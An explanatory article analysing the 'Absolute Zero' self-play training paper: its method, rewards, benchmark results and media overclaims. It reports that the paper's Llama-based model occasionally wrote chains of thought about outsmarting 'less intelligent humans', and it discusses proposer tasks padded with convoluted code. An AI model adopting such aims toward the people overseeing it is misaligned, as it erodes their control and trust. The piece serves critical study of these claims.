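# The "Absolute Zero" self-play paper, its "uh-oh moment" and the claim that AI taught itself

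## The paper and the two claims it became known for

In May 2025, a group led from Tsinghua University in Beijing published Absolute Zero, a method for training language models. A single model writes small programming puzzles, tries to solve them and learns from the results, while a Python interpreter checks the answers. Two claims about the method spread well beyond machine-learning research. One was that an AI had taught itself to reason with no data, which refers to a stage of training for which the researchers collected no questions or answers. The other was that the AI wrote, while teaching itself, that it wanted to outsmart humans. This refers to a passage about outsmarting "less intelligent humans" from a version built on Meta's Llama model. The researchers called the passage an "uh-oh moment".

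Both claims circulated in strong forms. Within days, a newsletter by Gargate Osorio and The PyCoach (2025), *Soon, We May No Longer Need Humans to Train AI Models*, said that "humans might soon be removed from the equation". A Wired report, excerpted in Slashdot's *AI Models Are Starting To Learn By Asking Themselves Questions*, suggested that AI can perhaps learn "in a more human way". The LessWrong post *Absolute Zero: Alpha Zero for LLM* repeated the line about outsmarting humans and asked how safety researchers should think about a learner that expands its own set of tasks. A Chinese-language blog, *「Reasoning, RLVR」论文*, went further and interpreted the line as an explicit goal of beating humans and a sign of power-seeking.

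The claims go back to one paper, *Absolute Zero*, by Andrew Zhao and ten co-authors at Tsinghua, the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence and Pennsylvania State University. They posted it as a preprint on 6 May 2025 and last revised it on 16 October 2025. It appeared in the proceedings of NeurIPS 2025, a major machine-learning conference. They also released their code, trained models and training logs.

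The wording of the central claim changed slightly between the preprint and the NeurIPS version of *Absolute Zero*. In the preprint's abstract, the model improves "without relying on any external data". The NeurIPS abstract has the more specific "without relying on any external human or distillation data", where distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A later sentence of the NeurIPS abstract still describes the system as "trained entirely without external data".

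### Base models, reinforcement learning and the zero setting

A large language model starts out as a program that predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a text. Its developers train it on an enormous body of mostly human writing, adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, to improve the predictions. This stage is called pretraining, and a model that has been through only pretraining is a base model. One example is DeepSeek-V3-Base, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It has 671 billion parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens from web pages and e-books, as Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*.

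A base model will continue any text, including a maths problem, but it does not reliably solve the problem. The conventional next step is supervised fine-tuning, in which the base model is trained to imitate worked solutions written by people or a stronger model.

Reinforcement learning needs no worked solutions. The model produces its own attempts, which are scored, and training makes the better-scoring behaviour more likely. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the score comes from an automatic check of the final answer, such as whether a number matches the correct one or a program passes its tests. The training set holds pairs (x, y\*), a question and its correct answer. The model writes an answer y, and training raises the expected reward E[r(y, y\*)], where r might be 1 for a match and 0 for a miss.

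DeepSeek's algorithm, group relative policy optimisation, is an example of how such a score changes the model. The model answers the same question several times. Each answer gets an "advantage", which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two answers out of eight are right, the average reward is 0.25, so each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, and training shifts the model towards the right ones. If all eight are right, or all eight wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question. The difficulty of the questions therefore matters a great deal, and Absolute Zero is designed around it.

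A model trained this way usually writes out its reasoning, called the chain of thought, before giving its final answer, often at length. Basic RLVR checks only the final answer and perhaps whether the response follows a required format, so strange or false statements can persist in the chain of thought as long as the answer is correct.

On 22 January 2025 DeepSeek posted *DeepSeek-R1*, which *Nature* published that September. The paper describes several models, including DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the company made by applying RLVR directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, with no worked solutions to imitate. This recipe became known as the zero setting. Guo and colleagues justify it partly by arguing that human solutions often leave out the steps in which a person reflects and checks, so imitating them may hold a model back.

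The "zero" in R1-Zero means only that the model trained without worked solutions. It still practised on a stock of problems, which *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) describes as coming from "unknown sources", and open projects that followed the recipe also used human-collected questions. Zhao and colleagues count 8,500 training examples for SimpleRL-Zoo, 57,000 for Open-Reasoner-Zero and 484,000 for PRIME-Zero. Absolute Zero is so named because it removes these questions as well.

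### The "aha moment"

"Uh-oh moment" plays on a phrase from the DeepSeek work. As R1-Zero's training went on, its responses grew longer and it began to recheck what it had written, often with a "wait" or an "alternatively". The DeepSeek team called this an "aha moment", a phrase from the model's own text. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) quotes the line "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment". Many readers took it as a sign that reinforcement learning alone had given a model the habit of reflection. The uh-oh moment invites a similar but more worrying reading, that self-play alone had given a model an attitude to humans.

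Later work made this much less surprising. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3-Base, before any reinforcement learning, already produced "Aha", "wait" and "verify the problem" when tested on 500 maths questions. R1-Zero reflected more often than its base model, but the reflection did not necessarily come with higher accuracy. DeepSeek also states in the Nature supplement that the base model had seen a large volume of worked reasoning in pretraining. The company says it added no synthetic text on purpose, but that some of the web pages it collected held many answers written by OpenAI's models.

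*Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026), the most thorough test so far, traced the word "wait" through the training histories of open models. It examined 18 runs in which developers had applied reinforcement learning to base models that hardly ever wrote the word. Accuracy on a standard set of maths problems rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but in 17 of the 18 runs "wait" stayed below 0.05 occurrences per 1,000 tokens. One of these models, Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, wrote it four times in almost 2.4 million tokens. By contrast, 13 of 14 models took up the word when developers fine-tuned them on other models' reasoning.

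OLMo-3, whose makers released every stage of its training, shows when the word became common. It was nearly absent after the main pretraining run. It jumped to about 4 per 1,000 tokens after "mid-training", a later stage that included reasoning traces, and reinforcement learning then raised it from about 5 to nearly 13. So reinforcement learning can amplify a verbal habit that a model already has, but it seldom creates one. The one exception among the 18 runs was a model built on Qwen3-4B, and Kou and colleagues suspect that the word was already latent in its base model.

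The finding concerns one word and when it appeared. It does not identify the documents a model learned the word from, or settle where a whole sentence about outsmarting humans came from. But it does mean that anyone who credits reinforcement learning with a striking phrase should first check whether the base model could already produce it. *Understanding Aha Moments* also cites a replication in which the model learned to correct itself in complex ways without ever adopting the human-sounding "aha" tone. DeepSeek toned down its human-like descriptions of its own model after comments from peer reviewers, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

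### Why have a model write its own questions?

Zhao and colleagues give two reasons. First, the supply of good questions with reliable answers depends on experts' time, and the group expects that building large, high-quality collections may soon take an unsustainable amount of effort as models improve. They see a similar shortage in pretraining. Second, if AI systems come to surpass people, tasks that people write "may offer limited learning potential for a superintelligent system".

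The supply argument looks less pressing given other work the paper cites. In one study, RLVR with a single human example came close to the results of training on thousands. In another, puzzles that a program generated from human-written rules improved a model's mathematics. Neither approach needs experts to write thousands of questions. Zhao and colleagues could fairly reply that people still chose the example and designed the puzzles, and that such sources of questions may run out as models get stronger. But that reply depends on their second reason, which their experiments cannot test, because the models they trained have between 3 and 14 billion parameters and are nowhere near exhausting the questions people could ask them.

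Another part of the paper's motivation is how to grade a model's answers. Researchers have studied "weak-to-strong" supervision, in which a weaker teacher guides a stronger learner. Zhao and colleagues propose replacing the teacher with automatic checks. Running a program gives the same result however capable the model is, and this check is harder to exploit than a second neural network trained to score answers. It works only where a program can check the answer, which is why the group chose coding puzzles.

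### Earlier self-play

The idea of a machine that sets its own exercises is more than twenty years old. Zhao and colleagues trace it to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who explored a pair of agents in papers from 2003 and 2011. One agent invented questions and the other tried to predict the answers, and each drove the other to improve.

The most famous successes came in board games. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, built in 2017, used no records of human games. It played itself millions of times and within days could beat earlier versions of AlphaGo, according to Scientific American. AlphaZero extended the approach to chess and shogi. Zhao and colleagues compare their own work to AlphaZero, and in both cases the practice gets harder as the learner improves, and nobody has to supply examples along the way. But the comparison is misleading in another respect, because AlphaZero started from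 random play, whereas the system the group built, the Absolute Zero Reasoner (AZR), starts from a base model already trained on a vast amount of human writing, including code.

Go also has fixed rules and a winner, while an open-ended supply of puzzles has neither, so the system needs a way to decide which puzzles are worth setting. Research on asymmetric self-play took up this problem. In a 2018 paper by Sukhbaatar and colleagues, one copy of an agent acts out a task and another copy has to repeat or undo it. The first copy gets a higher reward when the second struggles. AZR's reward for setting puzzles is similar.

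The most similar earlier work with language models is probably Minimo, a 2024 system in which one agent proposes mathematical conjectures and another tries to prove them, with formal logic used to check the proofs. Other projects had a language model judge its own answers, which brings back the problem of unreliable judgments, or trained it on human questions without their answers. Zhao and colleagues say they were the first to use self-play to draw out long chains of thought and the first to build the tasks from Python programs with their inputs and outputs.

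### What a judge of the claims has to ask

Judging whether an AI taught itself requires knowing what people supplied, including the text used to train the base model, the prompts and the scoring rules. It also requires knowing how much the AI improved and what it was compared with. A score far above that of the base model before further training may be unremarkable next to that of a rival trained on a few thousand human questions.

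The first question about the passage on outsmarting humans is what the researchers had asked the model to write when it produced those words, and the second is how often it wrote such things. Zhao and colleagues write that the Llama version "occasionally" produced worrying chains of thought, and elsewhere that they saw "several instances". They quote one of these, which is the passage that spread.

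## How the model sets and solves its own coding tasks

In AZR, the same model writes Python tasks as the proposer and tries to answer them as the solver. Each task consists of a program p, an input i and the program's output for that input, o = p(i). The solver gets part of this triplet and has to supply the rest.

A training step goes through these stages:

1. The system draws six earlier tasks at random from a store called the buffer and copies them into the proposer's prompt.
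2. The model writes a new program and an input for it, under instructions to make the program different from those six.
3. Python runs the program. If the task passes a few checks, the output completes the triplet, which joins the buffer.
4. The model, now in the role of solver, receives the task with one part missing and writes an answer.
5. Python checks the answer, and the system scores both the task and the answer.
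6. A reinforcement-learning update adjusts the parameters of the one model that did both jobs.

Zhao and colleagues use 64 proposals and 64 answers for each of three task types, or 384 responses per step. Their settings list 500 steps.

The buffer needs some content before the first step, so the researchers supply a single triplet built on the identity function, a program that returns its input unchanged. The base model writes its first tasks from this example, then draws on its own earlier tasks until it has 256 that pass the checks. The model does not learn anything during this stage. Zhao and colleagues say it could have started without the identity function. They included it to show that users can seed the buffer with any programs they like, and chose the simplest one.

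### Three task types from one program

A program from the paper's appendix can illustrate all three task types. It sorts a list of n numbers, multiplies each by n minus its position (counting from zero) and adds up the results. For [1, 2, 3, 4] it computes 1×4 + 2×3 + 3×2 + 4×1 = 20.

In a deduction task, the solver sees the program and the input [1, 2, 3, 4] and has to predict the output, 20. This amounts to running the code by hand.

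In an abduction task, the solver sees the program and the output 20 and has to find an input that produces it. Several inputs work, including [4, 3, 2, 1], because the program sorts the list, and [20], because a list with one number gives 20×1. Python runs the program on the solver's input, and any input that returns 20 counts as correct, even if it differs from the proposer's original.

In an induction task, the solver has to write the program itself. The proposer takes a program from the buffer and writes a set of inputs for it (ten in the paper's example), along with a message to the solver. Python computes the outputs. The solver then sees the message and half of the input-output pairs, and Python tests the solver's program on the remaining pairs. If no pairs were hidden, a program could pass by listing the known answers in a chain of if-statements.

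The message is there because infinitely many programs fit any five examples, but it can also reveal most of the solution. For the sorting program, the message describes sorting the list, multiplying each element by n − i and computing the sum, which is the whole program in English. The solver hardly needs the examples and just has to turn the description into code. The instructions forbid the proposer to put the code itself in the message, but the system does not otherwise limit the message's content or check whether it is true.

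### Which tasks get through

A proposed task has to pass three automatic checks. The program has to run on its input without an error and return something. It must not use any of 15 listed Python modules and functions, which include clocks, random-number generators and tools for starting other processes. It also has to give the same output twice in a row, so that there is a fixed value to check the solver's answer against. A deterministic program gives the same output every time, but Zhao and colleagues check only two runs to save computing time. A program whose output changed on one run in a hundred would pass this check about 98% of the time, though the ban on clocks and random-number generators removes the most obvious causes of varying output.

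Every valid task enters the buffer, whatever reward it later earns. If too few proposals pass in a step, the system fills the gap with older tasks.

These checks establish that a task has a definite answer, but not that it is a good task. In one of the paper's examples, the proposer's output describes a problem that needs "deep algorithmic reasoning", in which a program rebuilds a matrix from a jumbled list. The proposer's program looks complicated but uses only the length of the list, so any list of 20 elements gives the required output. The comments in the code also describe a step involving prime numbers that the program never carries out.

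### Scoring the proposer

The proposer's score is supposed to reflect how much the model can learn from a task. Measuring that directly would mean training on each task and testing the model again, so AZR uses a simpler stand-in. The current model attempts the task eight times. If r̄ is the share of correct attempts, the learnability reward is:

- 0, if r̄ = 0 or r̄ = 1
- 1 − r̄, otherwise

A task earns no reward if the model solves it in all eight attempts or in none. Otherwise, the reward is the fraction of attempts that fail, so a task with two correct attempts earns 1 − 2/8 = 0.75 and one with seven earns 0.125. The highest reward, 0.875, goes to a task with exactly one correct attempt. The formula therefore favors the hardest tasks that the model can still solve, although Zhao and colleagues write that tasks of "moderate difficulty" earn the most.

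Chance variation between batches brings the formula somewhat closer to the paper's description. Suppose each attempt has the same chance p of being correct. Averaged over many batches of eight attempts, the reward is (1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸. The second term is there because a very hard task will often get no correct attempts and so earn nothing. A task with a 1% chance of success earns only about 0.07 on average, while one with a 50% chance earns about 0.50. The average peaks at 0.65 when p is about 0.26, so a proposer does best in the long run with tasks that the solver gets right roughly one time in four.

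Earlier research on reinforcement learning suggested that models learn most from questions they answer correctly about half the time. In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) used AZR's own code to test whether rewarding tasks of that difficulty would work better. They replaced the reward 1 − r̄ with 1 − 2|r̄ − 0.5|, which is highest when four of eight attempts are correct.

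| Correct attempts out of 8 | Original reward | Reward with a 50% target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |

The new formula ranks the tasks very differently, but the final validation accuracy fell by only 2%, so the exact shape of the reward does not seem to matter much. R-Zero, a similar self-play system, had used the 50% target successfully, but Chae and colleagues conclude that other parts of that system probably explain its gains.

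The proposer's tasks did get harder, though. Chae and colleagues took 800 deduction questions from different points in training and had a 7-billion-parameter AZR model and its base model answer each one eight times. The models solved questions from later in training less often and gave longer answers to them. Zhao and colleagues also found that the programs became more complex and more varied during training.

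A harder task is not always more instructive, but the formula gives the same credit to a task that needs a clever idea and to one whose code is merely tangled. The paper contains slight evidence of tangling. For the same job, the proposer's programs scored on average 0.27 points higher than the solver's on a measure of code complexity, which Zhao and colleagues interpret as the proposer making its code more convoluted.

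### Scoring the solver and updating the model

The solver's basic reward is the usual 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one. Python compares the answers' values, not their text, so two sets with the same members in a different order count as equal. AZR then adds penalties for wrong answers and bad formatting, so a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer in the right format earns −0.5 and a badly formatted one earns −1. A proposal that fails the checks counts as badly formatted, so the proposer does better with a useless but valid task, which earns 0, than with an invalid one.

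A small model can spend much of its training learning to format its proposals. Wingard's *reproducing absolute zero* describes a five-day attempt by three participants in ARENA, a training programme for AI safety researchers, to replicate AZR with a 3-billion-parameter model and a narrow family of number problems. The proposer's reward stayed below zero until about step 180 of 200, when the model learned to format its proposals. Until then, the solver had practised mostly on problems the team had generated in advance. Its accuracy on held-out problems rose by about 10 percentage points over the whole run, but dropped just as the proposer's formatting improved. This is weak evidence about the full-sized system, which used larger models and general Python programs, but it shows that a rising solver score doesn't necessarily mean the model is learning from its own tasks.

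Before the update, AZR converts each reward into an advantage using the same formula as DeepSeek's algorithm. DeepSeek's algorithm compares several answers to the same question, but AZR trains the solver on one answer per task and compares it with the answers to other tasks of the same type. It also compares each proposal with other proposals of the same task type. The two roles and three task types make six groups, each with its own mean and standard deviation.

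To see what this does, take groups of four answers instead of 64. Suppose that the model gets three out of four deduction tasks right, and one out of four abduction tasks:

- The deduction rewards are 1, 1, 1 and −0.5, with a mean of 0.625. Each correct answer gets an advantage of about +0.58 and the wrong one −1.73.
- The abduction rewards are 1, −0.5, −0.5 and −0.5, with a mean of −0.125. The correct answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.

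A correct answer therefore counts three times as much in the task type where the model is weaker. If all eight answers shared one baseline, every correct answer would get +1 and every wrong one −1. Separate baselines also keep the proposer's rewards, which never exceed 0.875, from seeming low compared with the solver's.

This arrangement may help explain why the 50% target brought no benefit. The argument for that target comes from methods like DeepSeek's, in which the model learns nothing from a question it always gets right. In AZR, a correct answer to an easy question still gets a positive advantage as long as the model gets other tasks of that type wrong.

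### Right answers from wrong reasoning

As in basic RLVR, none of these rewards depends on the reasoning before the answer. The answer can even contradict the reasoning, as in the paper's example of the sorting program. The solver works through [1, 2, 3, 4] with the multipliers 3, 2, 1 and 0 instead of 4, 3, 2 and 1, and gets 10 where the task states 20. It suggests that the stated outputs may contain an error, but then writes a program with the correct multipliers.

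The solver's check of that program is also wrong. It reaches 20 for the first list by using the multipliers 3, 4, 3 and 0, and it gives "corrected" outputs of 13 for [1, 2, 2, 3] and 0 for [5]. The program returns 17 and 5, which are the correct outputs. Zhao and colleagues say that the model goes through the cases here and confirms that they all pass, which is too generous. Python tests only the program, so the response would get the same reward if its reasoning were flawless.

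A stranger example comes from the Llama version, the model that produced the "uh-oh moment". The task is to predict whether a short program returns True or False for the word "cookie". The reasoning includes a value, "codecandide", that appears nowhere in the program, and a claim that a false condition holds "for a minute". The final answer, False, is correct, but with only two possible outputs, a guess would also have had a good chance of being right.

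The proposer's score likewise depends on whether its program runs and how often the solver succeeds, not on the reasoning it wrote beforehand. AZR also omits the penalty that many training methods use to keep a model's outputs close to those of its starting version, so the wording of the model's reasoning is freer to drift.

### Variants that did not help

Several attempts to improve the proposer had little effect. In one, the researchers asked it to build about half of its new programs out of one to three old ones, so that tasks would grow harder as they accumulated. But the model often wrote a new program f that just returned the result of the old program g, so that f(g(x)) = g(x) and the task was no harder. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a penalty for such shortcuts might fix the problem, but they did not pursue it because the variant made no significant difference to performance.

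Extra rewards for complex or varied programs also made no significant difference, and neither did a fourth task type, in which the solver predicted what error a faulty program would raise. The researchers saw signs that training might collapse when the system favoured recent tasks as examples for the proposer, so they kept choosing examples uniformly at random. They also tried filling the initial buffer with programs from LeetCode, a collection of human-written coding problems. The model then started out better at coding but levelled off at about the same point as before, and it did worse at mathematics.

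Two attempts to stop tasks from giving away their answers made the results worse. In one, the researchers removed the comments that often explained what a program did. They expected this to give the solver better practice, but performance dropped significantly. They suspect that the comments had served as hints, which made some otherwise impossible tasks solvable. The reward formula fits this explanation because a hint that takes a task from no correct attempts to one raises the proposer's reward by 0.875, while each further correct attempt lowers it by 0.125.

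Some programs also had global variables, values defined outside the main function, that could reveal the answer. Removing these reduced performance on the self-play tasks, possibly because the proposer then earned rewards for programs that differed from the ones it had written. Zhao and colleagues left the variables in for their final experiments, arguing that the solver may still learn from reasoning toward an answer that the program already reveals.

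## Did the AI teach itself without data?

Newsletters made the strongest claims. WorkOptional's *AZR*, a company newsletter, ran a headline about an AI that "might not need us anymore" and said that AZR learned entirely from scratch, without scraping the internet or reading textbooks. AI Fire's *Trillion Dollar AI Reset, Still Underhyped* also said the model was "trained from scratch, using no external datasets". Gargate Osorio and The PyCoach used a milder headline but wrote that AZR had never seen a human-written training example. A blog on AI in higher education repeated the title of a YouTube video by Matthew Berman, *New "Absolute Zero" Model Learns with NO DATA* (2025).

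Most of these statements are false as written. AZR starts from a pretrained model, either Meta's Llama 3.1 or one of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, not from scratch. Building on this mistake, WorkOptional went on to suggest that AZR "sidesteps inherited bias" and could therefore transform hiring tools. But self-play on coding puzzles does nothing to remove biases that a model picked up in pretraining.

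Zhao and colleagues put "No data" for AZR in their list of what each system trained on. That is accurate only for the self-play stage, apart from the one trivial program that seeded the buffer.

### What people supplied

The largest human contribution was the text used to train the base model. Before self-play, the 7-billion-parameter coding version of Qwen2.5 already scored 80.5% on HumanEval+, a test of writing short Python functions. After AZR training, it scored 83.5%.

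Traces of pretraining also appear in the self-play. In one of the paper's examples, the model's explanation of a program switches from English to Chinese for a remark about avoiding duplicate pairs. The researchers' prompts are in English, so the model must have learned Chinese before the self-play began.

Some of the puzzles resemble well-known problems. Zhao and colleagues mention a task that computes a triangle's area with Heron's formula, which is about two thousand years old. Another asks for the longest stretch of a list with at most k distinct values, a common exercise for programmers. Nobody gave the model these problems during self-play, but its pretraining data probably included many like them.

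People also wrote the instructions. The prompts for the proposer suggest trees, heaps, graphs, dynamic programming, recursion and backtracking as ways to make a program hard to predict. The researchers chose the three task types, the reward formula and the penalties, and people wrote the Python interpreter that checks every answer.

The model never trained on the human-written benchmarks, but they influenced its training indirectly. The researchers decided which variants of the method to keep based partly on benchmark results. For example, they dropped the error-prediction task because it took extra computing without improving those results.

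### What the scores show

Zhao and colleagues tested their models on three coding benchmarks and six maths benchmarks. The overall score is the mean of the coding average and the maths average. In the best-known result, AZR raised the 7B coding model's overall score from 40.2 to 50.4. Open-Reasoner-Zero, the best rival trained on human questions, scored 48.6.

That rival started from a different model, however. Open-Reasoner-Zero grew out of the plain Qwen2.5-7B, not the coding version. Grouping the results by starting model gives a fairer comparison:

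| Starting model | Further training | Coding | Maths | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | AZR | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SimpleRL-Zoo (8,500 maths problems) | 54.0 | 38.5 | 46.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Open-Reasoner-Zero (57,000 maths and science problems) | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | None | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | AZR | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
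| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | AceCoder, better version (22,000 coding examples) | 60.0 | 28.5 | 44.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 28.5 | 3.4 | 16.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AZR | 31.6 | 6.8 | 19.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SimpleRL-Zoo | 33.7 | 7.2 | 20.5 |

AZR scores 1.8 points below Open-Reasoner-Zero when it starts from the plain base model and 1.8 points above it when it starts from the coding model, so the record depends on the starting model. On Llama, training on human questions also did better than AZR. On the coding model, AZR clearly beat AceCoder, mostly because of its maths score.

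These are still good results for a method that uses no collected questions. AZR brought the plain model level with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Alibaba's fine-tuned version, which scored 46.7. Zhao and colleagues say Alibaba fine-tuned that version using a million worked examples and 150,000 reinforcement-learning pairs.

Some newsletters also overstated the scores. Gargate Osorio and The PyCoach wrote that one version of AZR solved about 83.5% of the coding tasks, but that was its score on HumanEval+ alone. It scored 31.7% on the harder LiveCodeBench and averaged 61.6% across the three coding tests. AI Fire reported that AZR matched or outperformed PRIME-Zero, the zero-setting rival trained on the most problems. This is true of the overall score, where PRIME-Zero reached 41.5, but PRIME-Zero averaged 45.8 in maths, compared with 39.1 for AZR's coding model. Two other maths-trained systems also beat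 AZR in maths.

Small differences in the table mean little. The AIME, an American maths competition, contributes 30 problems from each of two years, so one problem is worth 3.3 points on that year's test and about 0.3 points in the overall score. AZR's lead of 0.5 over SimpleRL-Zoo equals less than two AIME problems. The coding model's jump from 6.7 to 20.0 on the 2024 AIME means it solved six problems instead of two.

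Zhao and colleagues used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most probable next token. This makes a test easy to repeat, but it does not show how much the score would change if they trained the model again. They report no repeated training runs and no error bars. The overall improvement is much too large and consistent to be chance variation between training runs, since it appears in every model they trained, but AZR's exact rank among its rivals is far less certain.

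Zhao and colleagues report that training on human coding data raised maths scores by only 0.65 points on average, against 10.9 and 15.2 points for the two 7B AZR models. That average exaggerates the contrast, because four of the six systems behind it started from fine-tuned Instruct models, which were already good at maths and had less to gain. The other two started from the same coding model as the AZR model that gained 15.2 points, and they improved by 3.6 and 4.6 points. AZR's gain is still several times larger, so the transfer from coding to maths seems real.

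### How much the self-set curriculum mattered

To find out which parts of AZR were responsible for the gains, Zhao and colleagues removed them one at a time and retrained the plain 7B model, which had started at 39.8:

| Version | Coding | Maths | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction tasks only | 54.6 | 32.0 | 43.3 |
| No induction tasks | 54.2 | 33.3 | 43.8 |
| No earlier tasks in the proposer's prompt | 54.4 | 33.1 | 43.8 |
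| No training for the proposer | 54.8 | 36.0 | 45.4 |
| Full AZR | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |

Training the model to write better tasks is the most distinctive part of the method, but leaving it out lowered performance by only 1.4 points, and about four fifths of the improvement remained. In that version, the model still wrote its own tasks, and its parameters still changed as it learned to solve them, but it received no reward for choosing tasks of a suitable difficulty. Zhao and colleagues concede that training the model to write tasks "may not be the most critical factor for now".

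Showing the proposer some earlier tasks and asking for something different made a difference of 3.0 points, so a simple instruction written by people contributed about twice as much as the learned skill of setting tasks. Practice only at predicting what programs output was enough for half of the total gain.

Chae and colleagues disagree, calling the proposer "the critical component for improvement" and citing the growing difficulty and variety of its tasks. Those trends are compatible with the ablation, because tasks can become harder without much affecting the final score. However, each of these versions was run only once, using the same model, and a larger model might benefit more from choosing its own tasks.

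The experiment that seeded the buffer with LeetCode problems gives more support to self-made tasks, since the model's own first attempts were at least as useful a starting point. But it changed only what the buffer started with. None of the experiments trained the same model by the same method on a full set of human-written puzzles, which would have been the most direct test of whether it matters who sets the tasks.

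### New ability or old ability drawn out

Even if the self-written tasks caused the improvement, it is unclear whether the models learned to solve problems they couldn't solve before or became more reliable at using what they had learned in pretraining.

The starting scores suggest that some of the gain is of the second kind. On Minerva, one of the maths benchmarks, the untrained coding models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters scored 18.4, 17.3 and 10.7. The 14B model also solved none of the 60 AIME problems. It probably did so badly because it often failed to work through a problem or give its answer in a usable form, not because the largest model knew the least maths. After AZR training, it scored 32.0 on Minerva and solved 13 AIME problems.

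The paper also found that larger models gain more. The overall improvements were 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points for the three sizes, from smallest to largest, which Zhao and colleagues consider an encouraging sign for scaling. But the 14B model started with a lower maths average than the 7B model, so part of its larger gain may be recovery from an unusually poor start.

Llama's score on LiveCodeBench rose from 0.0 to 8.5 with AZR, which accounts for nearly all of its improvement in coding. But SimpleRL-Zoo, which trains on maths problems, raised the same score to 7.4. Maths practice is unlikely to have taught Llama much programming, so both kinds of training probably taught it to produce an answer that the test could accept.

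Starting from a model with extra pretraining on code apparently helped AZR as much as doubling the model's size. Averaging the paper's benchmark results gives the plain 14B model an overall score of about 50.1 after AZR training, slightly below the 7B coding model's 50.4.

A more direct way to separate the two readings is to measure pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. Suppose a base model solves a problem in 2% of its attempts and training raises this to 50%. The trained model is far better on a single try, but with 256 tries the base model has a 99% chance of finding the answer too, so it already had the ability. If training had created a new ability, the trained model should stay ahead however many tries both models get.

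Yang Yue and colleagues applied this test to reinforcement learning in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). Zhao and several others from the Absolute Zero team co-wrote the paper. Chae and colleagues cite it for the view that RLVR mainly helps a model find good answers in fewer attempts, and does not give it new ways to reason.

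Chae and colleagues then ran the test on AZR itself, using the 3B and 7B coding models. They allowed up to 512 attempts on two coding benchmarks and up to 2,048 on the AIME. AZR did better than the base models with few attempts but worse with many. The base models' advantage with many attempts was not statistically significant, so AZR may not have lost any of their range of abilities, but there was no sign that it had extended that range.

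They also argue on theoretical grounds that reinforcement learning cannot reinforce an answer that the model has no chance of producing. Taken literally, this rules out very little, because a language model gives some tiny probability to almost any sequence of tokens. In practice, though, the model will never write most of those sequences. Training can change which ones it writes, since a solution that was once too rare to appear may become likely enough after the model has learned some of the steps.

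The pass@k test has a weakness, at least on the AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Someone guessing at random 2,048 times would have about an 87% chance of hitting the right one. The base models do not guess at random, but some of their successes over thousands of attempts could still be luck rather than hidden ability. This objection applies much less to the coding benchmarks, where a program has to pass a set of tests.

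Measurements of the models' internals do not settle the question. Chae and colleagues found that AZR's outputs became less varied during training, as they do in ordinary RLVR, which fits the idea that training makes the model favor answers it could already give. But AZR changed more than half of the 7B coding model's parameters, while AceCoder changed about 6% of them. The model may learn more from self-play, or self-play may make many small changes that have little effect.

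On balance, the evidence suggests that AZR mostly made models of this size better at using what they had learned from human text. This is still valuable, because someone with a new maths problem usually wants one answer and has no way to pick the right one out of 500.

### Whether the gains last

Zhao and colleagues describe a loop that can in principle run indefinitely. In their experiments, the 7B and 14B models were still improving on coding-puzzle benchmarks after 200 steps, while the 3B model seemed to level off. Researchers have continued to work on similar systems. *LongZero* (2026), which applies the approach to long documents, lists versions for games and for AI agents. In several of these projects, the gains stalled.

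R-Zero, from 2025, is the best-studied example. It trains two copies of a model, a challenger that writes questions and a solver that answers them. It checks the answers by measuring how far the solver's repeated answers agree, so it does not need Python. R-Zero's developers reported that progress levelled off after a few rounds, according to *SPADE* (2026).

*Questioning the Questions* (2026) identifies one reason. The researchers took 200 questions from each of five rounds of R-Zero and had a stronger AI model judge whether they made sense. The share of valid questions fell from 76.5% to 39.5%. R-Zero's filter made the problem worse because it keeps questions on which the solver's answers partly agree, and badly posed questions can easily produce that pattern, just as usefully difficult ones do. When the researchers trained a 4B model on repaired versions of the questions, it averaged 49.9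 on seven maths benchmarks, against 46.5 with the originals.

AZR has better protection against this failure, because Python computes the correct answer to every puzzle. But puzzles with correct answers can still become repetitive. *R-Diverse* (2026) warns that self-play training often collapses after early gains, and blames questions that look different but exercise the same skill. A system can also return to old types of question in later rounds if it compares new questions only with others in the same batch.

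Better checking and more variety may not be enough to keep every system improving. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trained models to search for information and found that their performance peaked within about 50 steps, with further rounds adding little or nothing. But *MM-Zero* (2026) trained models that reason about images, and their average accuracy was still rising in the fifth round. So stalling is common but not inevitable, and five rounds are too few to show how long such progress can continue.

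Some successors use human material again. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) keeps R-Zero's loop but shows the challenger a few human-written examples and mixes human questions into the solver's training. In Meta's *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025), one model plants bugs in existing software and then repairs them. The model invents the bugs, and its failed repairs become harder bugs for it to fix, but it needs a real codebase to put them in.

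## What the "uh-oh moment" output shows

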